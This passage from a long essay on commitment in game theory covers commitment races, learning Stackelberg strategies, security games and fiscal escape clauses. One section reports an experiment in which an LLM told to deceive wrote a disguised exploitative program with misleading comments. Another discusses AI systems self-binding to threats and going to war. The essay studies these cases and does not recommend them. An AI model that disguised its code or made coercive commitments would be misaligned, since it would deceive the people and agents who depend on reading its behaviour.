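| Knows it, and the buyer is aware of this | $150 |
| Knows it secretly | $650 |
| Knows it, but is visibly bound to sell at $1,700 | $300 |

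In the last row, the seller has delegated the sale to a readable program that accepts $1,700 whatever the inspection shows. If the car is sound, the seller gives up $700 for nothing, much as the committed agent does by paying the stranger on heads. The buyer makes the offer only because the program would accept $1,700 even for a sound car.

Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argued that the usual examples of harmful information compare two different games. He places both situations inside one larger game and improves only one player's information. In equilibrium, that player can't end up worse off. The secret inspection is this kind of change if the buyer has no reason to suspect it. The known inspection also changes what the buyer believes, which causes the loss.

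A source-code commitment makes this kind of secrecy difficult. If the seller's program reads the inspection report and its code is public, the buyer can see that the sale depends on the report. Program games therefore tend to put players in the second or fourth row of the table. The third row is available only to someone who can hide part of what determines the decision.

People outside the game can also use information to influence it. In *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990) study a "maven", someone who doesn't play but knows something that matters to the players. They ask which outcomes the maven can make the game's only equilibrium by choosing what to tell the players. A mechanic who inspects the car has some of this power. If the mechanic tells only the seller the result, and the buyer knows the seller was told, each side's average gain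 falls to $150. If the mechanic tells both, it returns to $300, because a sound car can then sell for $2,700 and a faulty one for $700.

*Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) describes a class of games in which more information benefits every player. In these games, once the players have the information, a single combination of payoffs is best for all of them. The car sale isn't in this class, because the buyer and seller want different prices. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) notes that in games where moving first is an advantage, the second player suffers from seeing the first player's move. Chicken is such a game, so both drivers have a reason to move first.

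### The commitment race

In the game of chicken, the first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins. In *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) examines the races to commit first that this kind of advantage sets off. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about. He calls them both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and they give in to any believable threat unless they have a reputation to protect.

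Suppose both drivers in Chicken have Alice's earlier payoffs, and let p be Alice's estimate of the chance that the other driver is already bound to dare. If she binds herself to dare, she crashes with probability p. Otherwise the other driver sees her commitment and swerves. If instead the other driver knows that she will yield, the other driver dares and she loses 1.

```
bind oneself to dare:  −10 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = −10p
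be known to yield:     −1
```

Alice does better to bind herself when p is below 1/10. If she puts p at 1/20, she expects to lose only 0.5. But if the other driver makes the same estimate at the same moment, both bind themselves and get −10. Each calculated sensibly from their own prior, but neither can correct the calculation after learning about the other.

Alice might notice that an argument that persuades her could also persuade the other driver. That would raise her estimate of p, perhaps above 1/10, and she would no longer want to bind herself. But to notice this she has to think about the other driver, and the same line of thought could lead her to conclude that the other driver has already committed. She would then do best to swerve. Soto argues that even a vague guess about a rival, or some thought about the basic incentives of the game, can be information that an agent regrets having.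 For the same reason, Kokotajlo says that "first" in such a race refers to how much each agent has learned about the other when it chooses, not to clock time.

A race can end badly even if nobody wants to bully anyone. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish unfair demands but use different formulas for fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both players the same fraction of the most they could have hoped for. Suppose systems A and B have 10 units to share, but B can use at most 5. The Nash solution gives them 5 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 6.67 and B 3.33. If A is committed to Kalai–Smorodinsky and B to Nash, their claims add up to 11.67, and each regards the other as the bully. They could have discovered the difference by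 talking before they committed, but in Kokotajlo's story they meet years afterwards and go to war.

Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo doubts this is much reassurance about advanced AI. People can't bind themselves for life at will, whereas an AI system might be able to do so just by changing its code. Its commitments may also be easier to believe, its threats may be harder to retaliate against, and concern for its reputation may restrain it less. Kokotajlo himself resolved to be updateless from then on when he first learned about updatelessness, and he was later glad he hadn't been able to commit to anything.

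### Would capable agents avoid the race?

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to a committed opponent. Suppose Yudkowsky and another player must agree on how to split $10 or get nothing, and he considers $5 each fair. If the other player demands $6, Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns slightly less than $5 on average, so the other player gains nothing by committing to it, however early.

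The same method works in Chicken. A fair agreement might be to toss a coin to decide who swerves, so that each driver loses 0.5 on average. If Alice meets a driver who is bound to dare, she can dare with a probability just above 1 in 20. The other driver then expects to lose slightly more than 0.5 and would have done better to accept the coin toss. Alice expects to lose about 1.45, compared with 1 if she swerved. The extra loss of 0.45 doesn't help her if the other driver is already committed. It is worthwhile only because other drivers may foresee her response and decide not to commit.

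But the other driver may be using the same method. Soto points out that an opponent could punish notions of fairness that differ from its own, hoping others will adopt its notion. Each side is then trying to shape the other's incentives, and neither gives way. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable agents to find a way of playing that doesn't reward such attempts to outwit one another. Soto thinks this is possible but sees no reason to expect it of most such agents, because what they do may depend on beliefs they held very early on.

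Wei Dai was also less confident than Yudkowsky. He wrote in the same discussion that he had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress. He could see what Yudkowsky would do in one particular game, but didn't know how to turn that into a general decision theory. He thought the answer might be that everyone tries to win the races as cleverly as they can, or some messy mixture of racing and trading. Yudkowsky then agreed that there was a basic structural problem he couldn't resolve, and said he had only been describing properties that a solution would need.

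Kokotajlo accepted that agents that deserve to be called rational would probably handle these situations well. He was less sure that the AI systems people actually build would be like that. An agent built on standard theories of rational choice makes the best response to whatever an opponent has done, and it may do well until it meets other agents. It might also get caught in a race before it is sophisticated enough to avoid one.

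Another commenter suggested that the follower should refuse to look, because a commitment has no effect on someone who can't see it. A driver in a blindfold gives the other driver no reason to throw away the steering wheel. The commenter added a scanner that beeps if the other car has swerved, so the blindfolded driver could still avoid some crashes. Kokotajlo replied that the best equipment depends on what the other driver will choose, so drivers who guess wrongly about each other can still crash. The blindfold protects a driver by removing the first condition for a source-code commitment, that others can read the program. It would also prevent the cooperation that readable programs make possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

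A commenter on Soto's post proposed a different dividing line, in which agents act on everything they work out by thinking but stay updateless about what they observe. They would then never have a reason to avoid thinking. They would lose money in the pi version of counterfactual mugging, but the commenter accepted this because such situations seemed rare. Soto doubted that there is a sharp boundary between calculation and observation. He worried more that some agents might not respect the boundary. If all the others do, an agent may gain by committing itself before it thinks, since they will work out what it has done and adapt.

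Greater intelligence doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. It helps with a task of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go. Soto compares bargaining between very capable agents to playing Go against a copy of oneself, which doesn't get easier as one improves. Such agents may find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to trick each other into giving up a larger share. In 2024 he put the chance that most AI systems far more capable than humans could easily coordinate without getting into commitment races at below 50%.

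In the Chicken example, Alice binds herself only if she thinks that fewer than one in ten opponents will dare regardless. Kokotajlo pointed out that real agents, whether humans or AI systems, are likely to have acquired defences against exploitation from evolution, culture or training. If these defences lead slightly more than a tenth of opponents to reliably refuse to yield, early commitment is no longer worthwhile, even for an agent that cares only about consequences. The commenter who doubted this noted that potential exploiters may already have committed themselves without taking the defences into account, and won't back down. Kokotajlo conceded that the defences could then lead to destructive fights, though he thought the overall outlook reasonably good.

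He also suggested that an agent could keep thinking about most subjects but put off thinking about what hostile agents might commit to until it had a better theory of bargaining. Soto similarly thinks some subjects may be safe to study early, such as safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off. The agent would still have to judge which subjects are safe before studying them, and it might meet a committed rival before it had finished learning.

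## Can the commitment be temporary?

The separate routine for cooperation that the LessWrong commenter heard about in 2012 could last for just one interaction, after which the agent would return to its ordinary way of making decisions. If the routine could test whether the other agents had chosen similar routines, that would be enough for cooperation, and the agent would give up little more freedom than it does with any single act.

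The commenter thought this made sense but still worried about flaws in the routine. An end date limits the damage from such flaws. Suppose an agent locks a routine for 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in the tenth round its opponent finds a way to defect without triggering punishment. The agent then gets 0 in each of the remaining 91 rounds, when it could have gotten 1 by defecting. If the lock lasts one round, the agent loses 1 point and repairs the routine. An end date helps only if the agent notices the flaw and can survive the round that reveals it. Each new version may also contain new flaws.

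### What can a short commitment still do?

If a commitment has an end date, the program can be rewritten, but only when the commitment expires. Suppose the soil disease reaches the farm in the third year and never leaves. Each year the farm plants grain in diseased soil, it earns 24 points less than it would by renting out the field. A farm bound for ten years loses 192 points, while one that binds itself a year at a time loses 24 and then changes its program. Whether the shorter commitment is worth as much to others depends on what they use it for.

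In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a temporary commitment is worth just as much as a permanent one. If both players submit new programs before every round and both always submit the copy-matching program, each earns 3 per round. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1 in that round. This holds even in the last round. Without programs, players who know which round is the last have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. The copy-matching program avoids this problem because it cooperates based on the text of the other player's program in the same round, not the threat of later punishment.

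Between rounds, both players can rewrite their programs based on what they have learned. But if only one player improves the text, the programs no longer match, and both players get a payoff of 1 until the programs match again. The players can avoid this by announcing a new text one round ahead, or by using programs that respond to what the opponent's program does rather than to its exact text.

Some partners need a commitment that lasts more than one round. Suppose a partner of the charity described earlier must spend 4 to set up a project that will bring it 1 a year from the charity's program. If the charity locks the program for a year, the partner can count on only 1 and won't start. A five-year lock leaves it with a gain of 1, and a ten-year lock with a gain of 6. The shortest useful term therefore depends on how long the partner takes to recover what it has spent. But if the charity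 discovers in the third year that a project does harm, a five-year lock forces it to keep paying for two more years, and a ten-year lock for seven.

Threats have a different weakness, which is that the other side can sometimes wait for them to expire. A program that controls Alice's car for one minute deters the other driver as well as a permanent one, because the cars will meet within the minute. Many contests with the payoffs of Chicken have no such deadline. Suppose Alice owns the only bakery in a town, and a rival is considering opening another. If the rival opens and Alice starts a price war, both lose 10. If she tolerates the rival, she loses 1. If the rival gives up and opens in another town, it loses 1. Alice binds herself to fight, but only for a year. If the rival loses 0.05 for each month it waits, it loses 0.6 by waiting out the year, which is less than the 1 it would lose by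 giving up. It then opens its bakery, and Alice, who is free again, tolerates it. Only a commitment of more than 20 months would have made the rival go elsewhere.

Alice could renew her commitment before it expires. As long as the rival has not opened, she has the same reason to commit as before. The rival then gains by waiting only if it can open in a gap between terms, or if Alice decides not to renew. She can close the gap by letting the terms overlap, but then she is never entirely free. The rival must also predict that she will renew, which it can't learn from the program alone.

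A short commitment is therefore enough when everything that others rely on happens before it ends. The seller of the used car needs to be bound only from the inspection until the sale. An agent facing counterfactual mugging must be bound before the coin toss and stay bound until the stranger has asked for the money, which may take a minute. Promises that partners must invest in, and threats against opponents who can wait, need longer terms, and the agent gives up more learning to make them. (An agent can also write in advance under what conditions it may leave before the end date, which raises problems of its own.)

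### Learning the best commitment by trial

An agent that commits for one round at a time can also learn what to commit to. Computer scientists have studied this in repeated Stackelberg games, where the leader doesn't know the follower's preferences. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009), in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, use this game to show why a leader would want to commit (the leader chooses the row, and the first number is the leader's payoff):

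| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If the players move at the same time, the leader plays up, which is better for it whatever the follower does. The follower therefore plays left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader visibly commits to playing down, the follower plays right, and the leader gets 3. The leader does better still by committing to a lottery. If it plays up with probability q, the follower expects q from playing left and 1 − q from playing right, so it plays right when q is below one half. At exactly one half the follower is indifferent, and the usual assumption is that it then does what the leader prefers. It plays right, and the leader expects 3.5.

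To calculate this value, the leader has to know the follower's payoffs. If it knows only that the follower switches from right to left at some value of q, it can search for that value by committing to a different q in each round. It starts with 0.5, and the follower plays right. It tries 0.75, and the follower plays left. The switch must lie between the two, so the leader tries 0.625 and then 0.5625, and the follower plays left both times. Each round halves the range, and after ten rounds it is narrower than a thousandth. The leader then settles on 0.5.

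The search lowers the leader's payoff while it lasts, because the leader earns less than 2 whenever the follower plays left. Over the ten rounds, it earns about 17.5 points less than if it had played 0.5 from the start. But a leader that never committed would earn only 2 per round, and the learning leader's total passes that leader's total in the twelfth round.

Real games have more actions, so the leader looks for boundaries instead of a single switching point. Every lottery over the leader's actions is a point in a space, and each of the follower's actions is the best response in one flat-sided region of that space. In the method of Letchford and colleagues, the leader first commits to random points until it has found at least one in every region that is not too small. At first it treats each region as if it might fill the whole space. It then commits to a point that could still belong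 to two regions, and the response shows that the point lies outside at least one of them. The leader repeatedly halves the distance between that point and a known point in the excluded region, as in the search above, until it finds a point on an undiscovered boundary. It tries a few more commitments close by to work out the direction of the boundary, and corrects its map. When the regions on the map no longer overlap, it calculates the best point in each and commits to the best of these.

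If the leader has d actions and the follower has k, this takes a number of rounds of the order of

```
F × k × log k  +  d × k² × L
```

where L is the number of digits of precision that the answer requires and F is 1 divided by the share of the space that the smallest relevant region takes up. If one region fills only a millionth of the space, F is a million, and the leader spends most of its time looking for that region at random. *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (2019) credits the method as the first of its kind but calls it highly inefficient in some cases, and *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (2024) describes cases in which both the original method and its 2019 successor fail.

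### When the followers keep changing

The search works because the leader faces the same follower, or at least followers with the same preferences, in every round. *Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) drops this assumption for security games, in which a defender divides its guards among several targets at random and attackers, who know the odds, choose where to strike. The US Coast Guard, the Federal Air Marshals Service and the police at Los Angeles airport have used algorithms that calculate such odds. In the repeated game, a different type of attacker may arrive each day. The defender knows which types exist but not which will come next, and an adversary may have chosen the order to make learning as hard as possible.

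Suppose one guard protects two buildings. The defender loses 1 if a thief strikes the unguarded building and nothing otherwise. Thieves of type A value the first building twice as much as the second, and thieves of type B the reverse. If the guard is at the first building with a probability between one third and two thirds, A still attacks the first building and B the second. Outside that range both attack the building with less protection, which is worse for the defender. Within it, the expected loss rises or falls in a straight line as the odds change, so the best choice must lie at one end:

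| Chance that the guard is at the first building | Loss against A | Loss against B |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

(Strictly, the defender stays just inside these limits, so that neither type is indifferent.) The defender now needs to consider only two commitments instead of infinitely many. In larger games, the list of corners to consider is also finite, though it can be very long.

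The defender keeps a running total of what each commitment on the list would have earned. If it learns each attacker's type, it can calculate this even for commitments it never tried, because it knows how every type would have responded. Each morning it draws a commitment at random, favouring those with the highest totals. The attacker sees the commitment drawn but not the odds of drawing it.

Balcan and colleagues measure success by regret, which is how much less the defender earned than the best fixed commitment would have earned in hindsight. Suppose 70 thieves of type A and 30 of type B arrive over 100 days. The best fixed commitment is to guard the first building two thirds of the time, with a total loss of 43.3. A defender who splits the guard's time evenly loses 50, so its regret is 6.7, or 0.067 a day. For T rounds, n targets and k types of attacker, they prove these bounds, where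 C stands for a constant:

```
defender learns the attacker's type:  regret ≤ C × √(T × n² × k × log(nk))
defender sees only the target:        regret ≤ C × T^(2/3) × n × k × log^(1/3)(nk)
```

Both bounds grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round approaches zero. To cut the average to a tenth, a defender who learns the attackers' types needs 100 times as many rounds, and one who sees only the targets needs 1,000 times as many. The second defender has to use some rounds to experiment. It divides the rounds into blocks and makes trial commitments at a few random points in each block, which helps it estimate how common each type is. In the example with two buildings, it doesn't need these trials because A and B attack different buildings, so the target reveals the type.

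These bounds ignore the time needed for the calculations. *Learning in Auctions* (2015) gives a faster method. With k types of attacker over T days, its average regret is at most 2√(k/T) a day when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. For two types of attacker, the bound is 0.28 over 100 days and 0.028 over 10,000. But the method requires a quick way of finding the best commitment against known attackers, and in large security games nobody has one that always works.

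The defender can get this result without changing its commitment every day. If it uses a method called Follow the Lazy Leader in a series of T rounds, it keeps each commitment for about √T rounds on average, ignoring constants and logarithms. That would be about 100 rounds in a series of 10,000. Balcan and colleagues see this as an advantage, because attackers need time to observe a commitment before they can respond to it. The defender can therefore keep each commitment for a long time and still learn, if the whole series is much longer than each term.

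The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because a fixed commitment can be a poor standard when conditions change. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) studies such a case. The bounds also assume that the loss in any single round can't exceed a fixed amount. A defender who loses everything in one day can't make up for it by learning afterwards.

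The bounds also depend on the list of types. Balcan and colleagues prove that if any type of attacker may come, no method can keep regret from growing in proportion to the number of rounds. Their proof uses three targets, and the defender loses nothing when the middle one is attacked. Each attacker chooses the middle target only if the defender's commitment falls within a certain range. The range for each new attacker is either the upper or the lower half of the previous one, with equal probability, so the defender guesses wrong half the time and expects to lose at least T/2 over T rounds. A fixed commitment inside the last range would have drawn every attacker to the middle target. A leader that commits one round at a time can learn how often the types it knows about appear, but to handle types nobody has listed it needs awareness growth, which these bounds don't cover.

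### Followers who mislead the leader

Letchford and colleagues assume that the leader faces either a new follower in every round or one that cares only about the current round. A follower that also cares about later rounds has a reason to lie. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) calls it overoptimistic to assume that attackers respond truthfully to a defender that is learning from them.

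In the search for q, an honest follower switches at 0.5. Suppose it pretends to switch at 0.25, playing left whenever q is higher. The leader's search then ends at 0.25, and the follower gets 0.75 in every later round instead of 0.5. Over the ten rounds of the search, the follower earns about 3.5 instead of 5.5, because it has to play left in rounds when right would have earned it more. It makes up the difference by the eighteenth round and gains from then on, while the leader gets 3.25 a round instead of 3.5.

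A leader that could not learn would not have this problem. The follower lies because the leader's next commitment depends on what the follower does now, just as the other driver dares because Alice's choice depends on his. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, propose that the leader should learn more slowly. They assume that the follower values a payoff in the next round at only a fraction γ of the same payoff now, perhaps because it may not be there to collect it. If the leader waits D rounds before it reacts to anything the follower does, and no payoff exceeds 1, a lie can gain the follower at most

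```
γ^D / (1 − γ)
```

The follower won't give up more now than it can gain later by lying. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the leader reacts at once, a lie can be worth up to 9. With a delay of 70 rounds, it is worth less than 0.01.

The follower may still lie when it loses almost nothing by doing so. In the example, the follower loses the difference between q and 1 − q by lying, which is below 0.01 only if q is within 0.005 of the true switching point. The leader can protect itself by settling on 0.49, where the follower has a clear reason to play right. The leader then earns 3.49 instead of 3.5. In larger games the leader needs more care, because a small lie near a boundary can change its payoff abruptly. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore combine the delay with search methods that tolerate small errors.

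The simplest way to add a delay is to run D copies of the search in turn, each using only its own results, but this can multiply the regret by D. In many games, the leader does better by collecting responses in batches and changing its plans only after each batch. For security games with n targets, Haghtalab and colleagues obtain regret on the order of n × (log T + 1/(1 − γ)), ignoring smaller factors, so the follower's patience adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. A leader that doesn't know how patient the follower is can run several versions with increasingly long delays and share results among them, though this somewhat increases the regret.

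The remedy weakens as the follower becomes more patient. At γ = 0.99, keeping the value of a lie below 0.01 takes a delay of more than 900 rounds, and no delay is long enough if the follower values the future as much as the present. The follower also has to believe that the leader will keep to the delay. In the model, the leader announces its whole method of learning before play begins and can't change it afterwards, so it avoids committing to a fixed action only by committing to a program that learns while it runs.

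### Language models that rewrite their programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested short commitments with language models as the programmers. In each of ten rounds, two copies of Kimi-K2 each wrote a plan in plain English and turned it into a Python program. The two programs then played ten moves of a game against each other, and each could read the other's current text as it ran and use it to choose moves. Before writing its next program, each model received the opponent's previous program and the full history of play. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran each pairing ten times.

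One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid where red and blue coins appear. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but taking a coin of the opponent's colour costs the opponent 2. Each model received one of three objectives:

| Objective | Payoffs | Typical programs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the score | Strongest in the Coin Game; results in the Prisoner's Dilemma depended on the opponent | A mixture of defence and exploitation |
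| Maximise the score, but cooperate where possible and don't deceive | Lower against the two other types, though only moderately | Mostly defences, with some copying of the opponent's logic |
| Maximise the score and deceive where it helps | Not much higher than their opponents' | The most attempts at exploitation, and nearly all the feints |

Agents of every type generally did best against the cooperative ones. The cooperative agents lost something to the others, but they could defend themselves with a new program in the next round, which may have kept their losses moderate.

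The programs used the opponent's text most in the first round. After that they read it much less, and the models relied on rewriting their programs instead. Another language model, GPT-4o, compared each program with the opponent's previous one and judged that only 9.9 per cent of the programs from the second round on showed no reaction to it. In the Coin Game the programs became more complex until the last round, when they became slightly simpler. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler over time, as the models settled on variants of tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Tit for tat works here because the programs played ten moves against each other and could watch the opponent's behaviour. In a game with a single move they could not have done this, so reading the text would probably have remained more important.

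A player that publishes a program for one round also gives others evidence about the next. In the ninth round of a Coin Game, a deceptive agent worked out from its opponent's previous program that the opponent always headed for a coin according to a deterministic rule. The agent wrote a program that calculated the opponent's next move and chose the best reply. It planned to disguise this program as a slightly improved version of a simple rule, with a decoy function and misleading comments. The finished program left out the decoy but kept some of the harmless-looking names. The opponent's old program was useful only because the opponent was likely to use the same rule again.

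Such names can mislead an opponent only if it relies on them. In a separate test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave several models the code of 239 strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. When Kimi-K2 reasoned step by step, it was right about 86.7 per cent of them, and about 83 per cent when all the names in the code were replaced with meaningless ones. It misjudged roughly one program in seven even when nobody had tried to disguise the code, so the condition that others can read the program held only in part.

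Another of their experiments is relevant to the difficulty of renewing a program without agreeing on its exact text. Two copies of the model DeepSeek-V3, without consulting each other, each wrote a program meant to cooperate if the opponent's text seemed similar enough to its own. Over ten runs of 20 moves, the programs cooperated 85.5 per cent of the time. After a move in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. The programs also took the history of play into account, so the similarity test may not explain all of this cooperation.

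Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types become more common. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their scores took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix of types. Short commitments that everyone can read and revise therefore don't guarantee that cooperation will spread.

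The experiments covered only two games with two players each. In the main experiments, both players were copies of the same model, which may make it easier for them to predict each other. Tit for tat was probably in the models' training data, so their success with it doesn't show that they would discover such a strategy in an unfamiliar game. The most important gap for the objection from lost learning is that no group of agents had to keep its first program for all ten rounds. Every agent could rewrite its program after each round, so the experiments can't show how much the agents gained from rewriting, or whether their opponents gained more.

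## Can a commitment leave room for exceptions?

An agent can use what it has learned by waiting for a commitment to end and then writing a new one. A commitment can also leave the agent some choice about how to respond to events while it is in force. How much choice it should leave depends on how much the right action varies and how far the agent would stray from that action if unconstrained.

### A rule or a free hand

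Suppose a town decides in advance how much its future councils may spend. Let θ be the amount, in millions, by which spending in a given year ought to differ from normal. It averages 0, and its variance (the average of its square) is σ². Each council learns θ during its year in office but wants to spend b more than it should. Spending the wrong amount costs the town the square of the error. The town can fix spending at the normal level or leave it to the council:

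```
fixed rule:    average of (0 − θ)²      = σ²
free council:  average of (θ + b − θ)²  = b²
```

The rule is better if σ² is less than b². Here σ² is the cost of lost learning, because the rule ignores everything the council finds out, and b² is the cost of the council's temptation. If b is 2, the average losses are:

| Right departure from normal spending | Fixed rule | Free council |
|---|---|---|
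| 1 or −1, equally likely | 1 | 4 |
| 3 or −3, equally likely | 9 | 4 |

A town that doesn't know σ² can leave its council free for a few years and watch how much the town's needs vary, since it can still adopt a rule later. The town loses b² in each of those years.

If a program could observe θ, the town could replace both the fixed rule and the free council with the published policy "spend θ". It would lose nothing, since this is ordinary conditioning. The difficulty arises when only the council can observe θ and would exaggerate it if asked.

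### A limit with freedom inside it

When the right amounts are 3 and −3, the town can do better than either the rule or the free council. Suppose it lets the council spend anything up to 3. When the right amount is 3, the council wants 5 but can spend only 3. When the right amount is −3, it spends −1, for a loss of 4, so the average loss is 2. The town does better still if it allows only two amounts, 3 and −3. A council that wants −1 then chooses −3, because −1 is closer to −3 than to 3, and the loss is zero. This works because the bias is small compared with the gap between the two kinds of year. If the right amounts are 1 and −1, the council wants 3 or 1 and would choose 1 over −1 in both cases. Setting an upper limit, at any level, then does no better than the fixed rule.

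More often the right amount can lie anywhere in a range. If every value of θ from −3 to 3 is equally likely, the average loss is 3 under the rule, 4 with a free council, and about 2.2 with an upper limit of 1 on spending. In a third of years, when θ is below −1, the limit makes no difference and the loss is 4. In the rest, the council spends exactly 1, which is the average of the right amounts in those years, and the average loss is 1.33. Some limit is clearly worth having, because a free council would spend more than 3 whenever θ is above 1, although the right amount is never that high.

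Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study the same problem for people who know that they will be tempted to spend too much. In their model a person will divide a sum of money between consumption now, c, and savings for later, k. The person judges each division differently beforehand and at the time:

```
beforehand:   θ × U(c) + W(k)
at the time:  θ × U(c) + β × W(k)
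```

U and W measure the satisfaction from present and later consumption, and θ measures how urgent present needs turn out to be. Temptation is represented by β, which is below 1 and so makes the person give savings too little weight. Nobody else can observe θ. The person can rule out some divisions in advance and must decide which ones.

One answer is to require a minimum level of savings and leave everything above it open. Amador and colleagues proved that this is the best possible commitment as long as the following quantity never falls as θ rises towards the level at which the minimum starts to bind:

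```
F(θ) + (1 − β) × θ × f(θ)
```

F(θ) is the probability that needs are no more urgent than θ, and f(θ) is the density, a measure of how common needs of exactly that urgency are. In practice, the density must not drop too steeply. When θ rises by 1 per cent, the density may fall by up to 11 per cent if β is 0.9, and by up to 3 per cent if β is 0.5. Where it falls faster, the person can gain by also ruling out a band of savings levels above the minimum, much as the town gained by allowing only 3 and −3. People who would have chosen a level inside the band then save either more or less, and the rule helps if enough of them save more.

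If the density drops too fast, the best commitment may involve "money burning", in which the person has to give up some of the money. Having to pay for the exception discourages people from claiming it when their needs are less urgent. Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* shows that money burning can be part of the best arrangement when needs have only two possible levels, and also for people whose needs are the most urgent. This corrects claims by Amador and colleagues that it is never necessary in either case.

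If an agent's source code commits it to a minimum or maximum, partners can check the limit in a line or two of code, and the agent can still respond within it to things nobody had thought of when it made the commitment. Halac and Yared, who study governments that are inclined to overspend, note that a fiscal constitution can't prescribe a policy for every possible shock, so some discretion may be best. But a limit that suits ordinary years can do great harm in an emergency.

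### Escape clauses

Even better councillors could have the council's bias. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government can have such a bias even if it wants exactly what the public wants. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once houses are there, it is best to protect them with dams. People who foresee this build the houses, and the government then builds the dams. The government would have done better to commit in advance to building no dams. Milton Friedman had already argued for fixed rules in economic policy because governments know too little about the timing and size of their policies' effects. Kydland and Prescott's argument holds even if governments know both.

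Their main example is inflation. They assume that unemployment falls below its normal rate when inflation is higher than people expected, and rises above it when inflation is lower. Suppose the normal rate is 5 per cent, each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by a point, and the harm to the public is the square of inflation plus the square of unemployment.

| Inflation people expect | Harm if the government keeps inflation at 0 | Harm if it does what is best at the time |
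|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 (unemployment 5) | 12.5 (inflation 2.5, unemployment 2.5) |
| 5 | 100 (unemployment 10) | 50 (inflation 5, unemployment 5) |

If people expect no inflation, a government that is free to choose the inflation rate creates some. People learn to expect this, and their expectations rise until they reach 5, the only rate at which the government creates as much inflation as people expect. Unemployment is then back at 5, and the harm is 50. If the government had been bound to zero inflation, unemployment would have been the same and the harm only 25.

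The fixed rule does more harm when something unusual happens. Suppose the town's right departure from normal spending is 1 or −1 in 98 years out of 100, and 10 or −10 in the other two. The town's average loss under the rule is then 2.98 a year, still less than the 4 it loses with a free council. The town can add an escape clause, which lets the council ignore the rule if it accepts a penalty of 20. In an ordinary year the council wants to depart by 3 or 1, so it counts its loss from obeying as at most 9, and it obeys. In an emergency it wants to depart by 12 or −8, so its loss from obeying would be at least 64, and it accepts the penalty instead. The town's average loss falls to 1.46, even counting the 20 as a loss to the town. The clause doesn't have to define an emergency, because the penalty keeps the council from using it in ordinary years.

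In 1992 the political economist Susanne Lohmann worked out an escape clause for central banks. A government appoints a central banker who cares more about low inflation than it does, but keeps the power to dismiss the banker, though using it would harm the government. After an ordinary shock, dismissal would do the government more harm than good, so the banker can hold inflation down. After an extreme shock, the government would dismiss a banker who held firm, so the banker foresees this and gives way to the government. Similarly, New Zealand's government can override its central bank in an economic crisis, and the British Treasury can give the Bank of England instructions for a limited time in extreme circumstances.

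An escape clause can fail because people expect the government to use it. Suppose the government in the inflation example faces a political penalty of 30 for breaking its promise of zero inflation. If people expect it to keep the promise, breaking it would reduce the harm by only 12.5, so the government keeps it. If they expect inflation of 5, breaking the promise reduces the harm by 50, so the government breaks it. The remaining harm and the penalty then total 80, which is worse than if it had made no promise, even though no shock has occurred. Before the euro, European governments fixed their exchange rates but could adjust them under stress, and economists had the same concern about that system. A penalty above 50 would prevent this failure, but it would also stop the government from breaking the promise in emergencies where doing so reduces the harm by less than the penalty.

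The political penalty is also hard to set. In a later article, Lohmann observed that in some theories of central banks the penalty for overriding the bank is in effect infinite, and in others it is in effect zero. She argued that it depends on the audience, since some breaches ruin an institution's credibility while others draw no protest. A program can automatically charge a fixed amount, whether or not anyone is paying attention.

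### Leaving for a price

The agent can also pay the cost of leaving to its partner. Suppose the mill lets the farm skip grain in any year in exchange for 10 points. In a year of soil disease the farm rents out the field for 4 and pays the 10, so it loses 6 instead of 20. If the disease has probability p, the farm can expect:

```
bound, may leave for 10:  8 × (1 − p) + (4 − 10) × p + 2
free:                     8 × (1 − p) +  4       × p
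```

With the way out, being bound is better by 2 − 10p, where p is the probability of the disease, so the commitment is worth making as long as p is below 1 in 5. Without the way out, the limit was 1 in 12. The mill should agree if 10 points cover what it loses when the farm delivers no grain. Neither needs to have heard of soil disease when they sign, but the farmer must recognise it in time once it comes.

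The penalty has to be high enough to keep the farm from leaving the mill for small gains. If a neighbour sometimes offers 12 for a field that would earn 6 with grain, a penalty below 6 would let the farm leave each time, while a penalty of 10 would make it stay.

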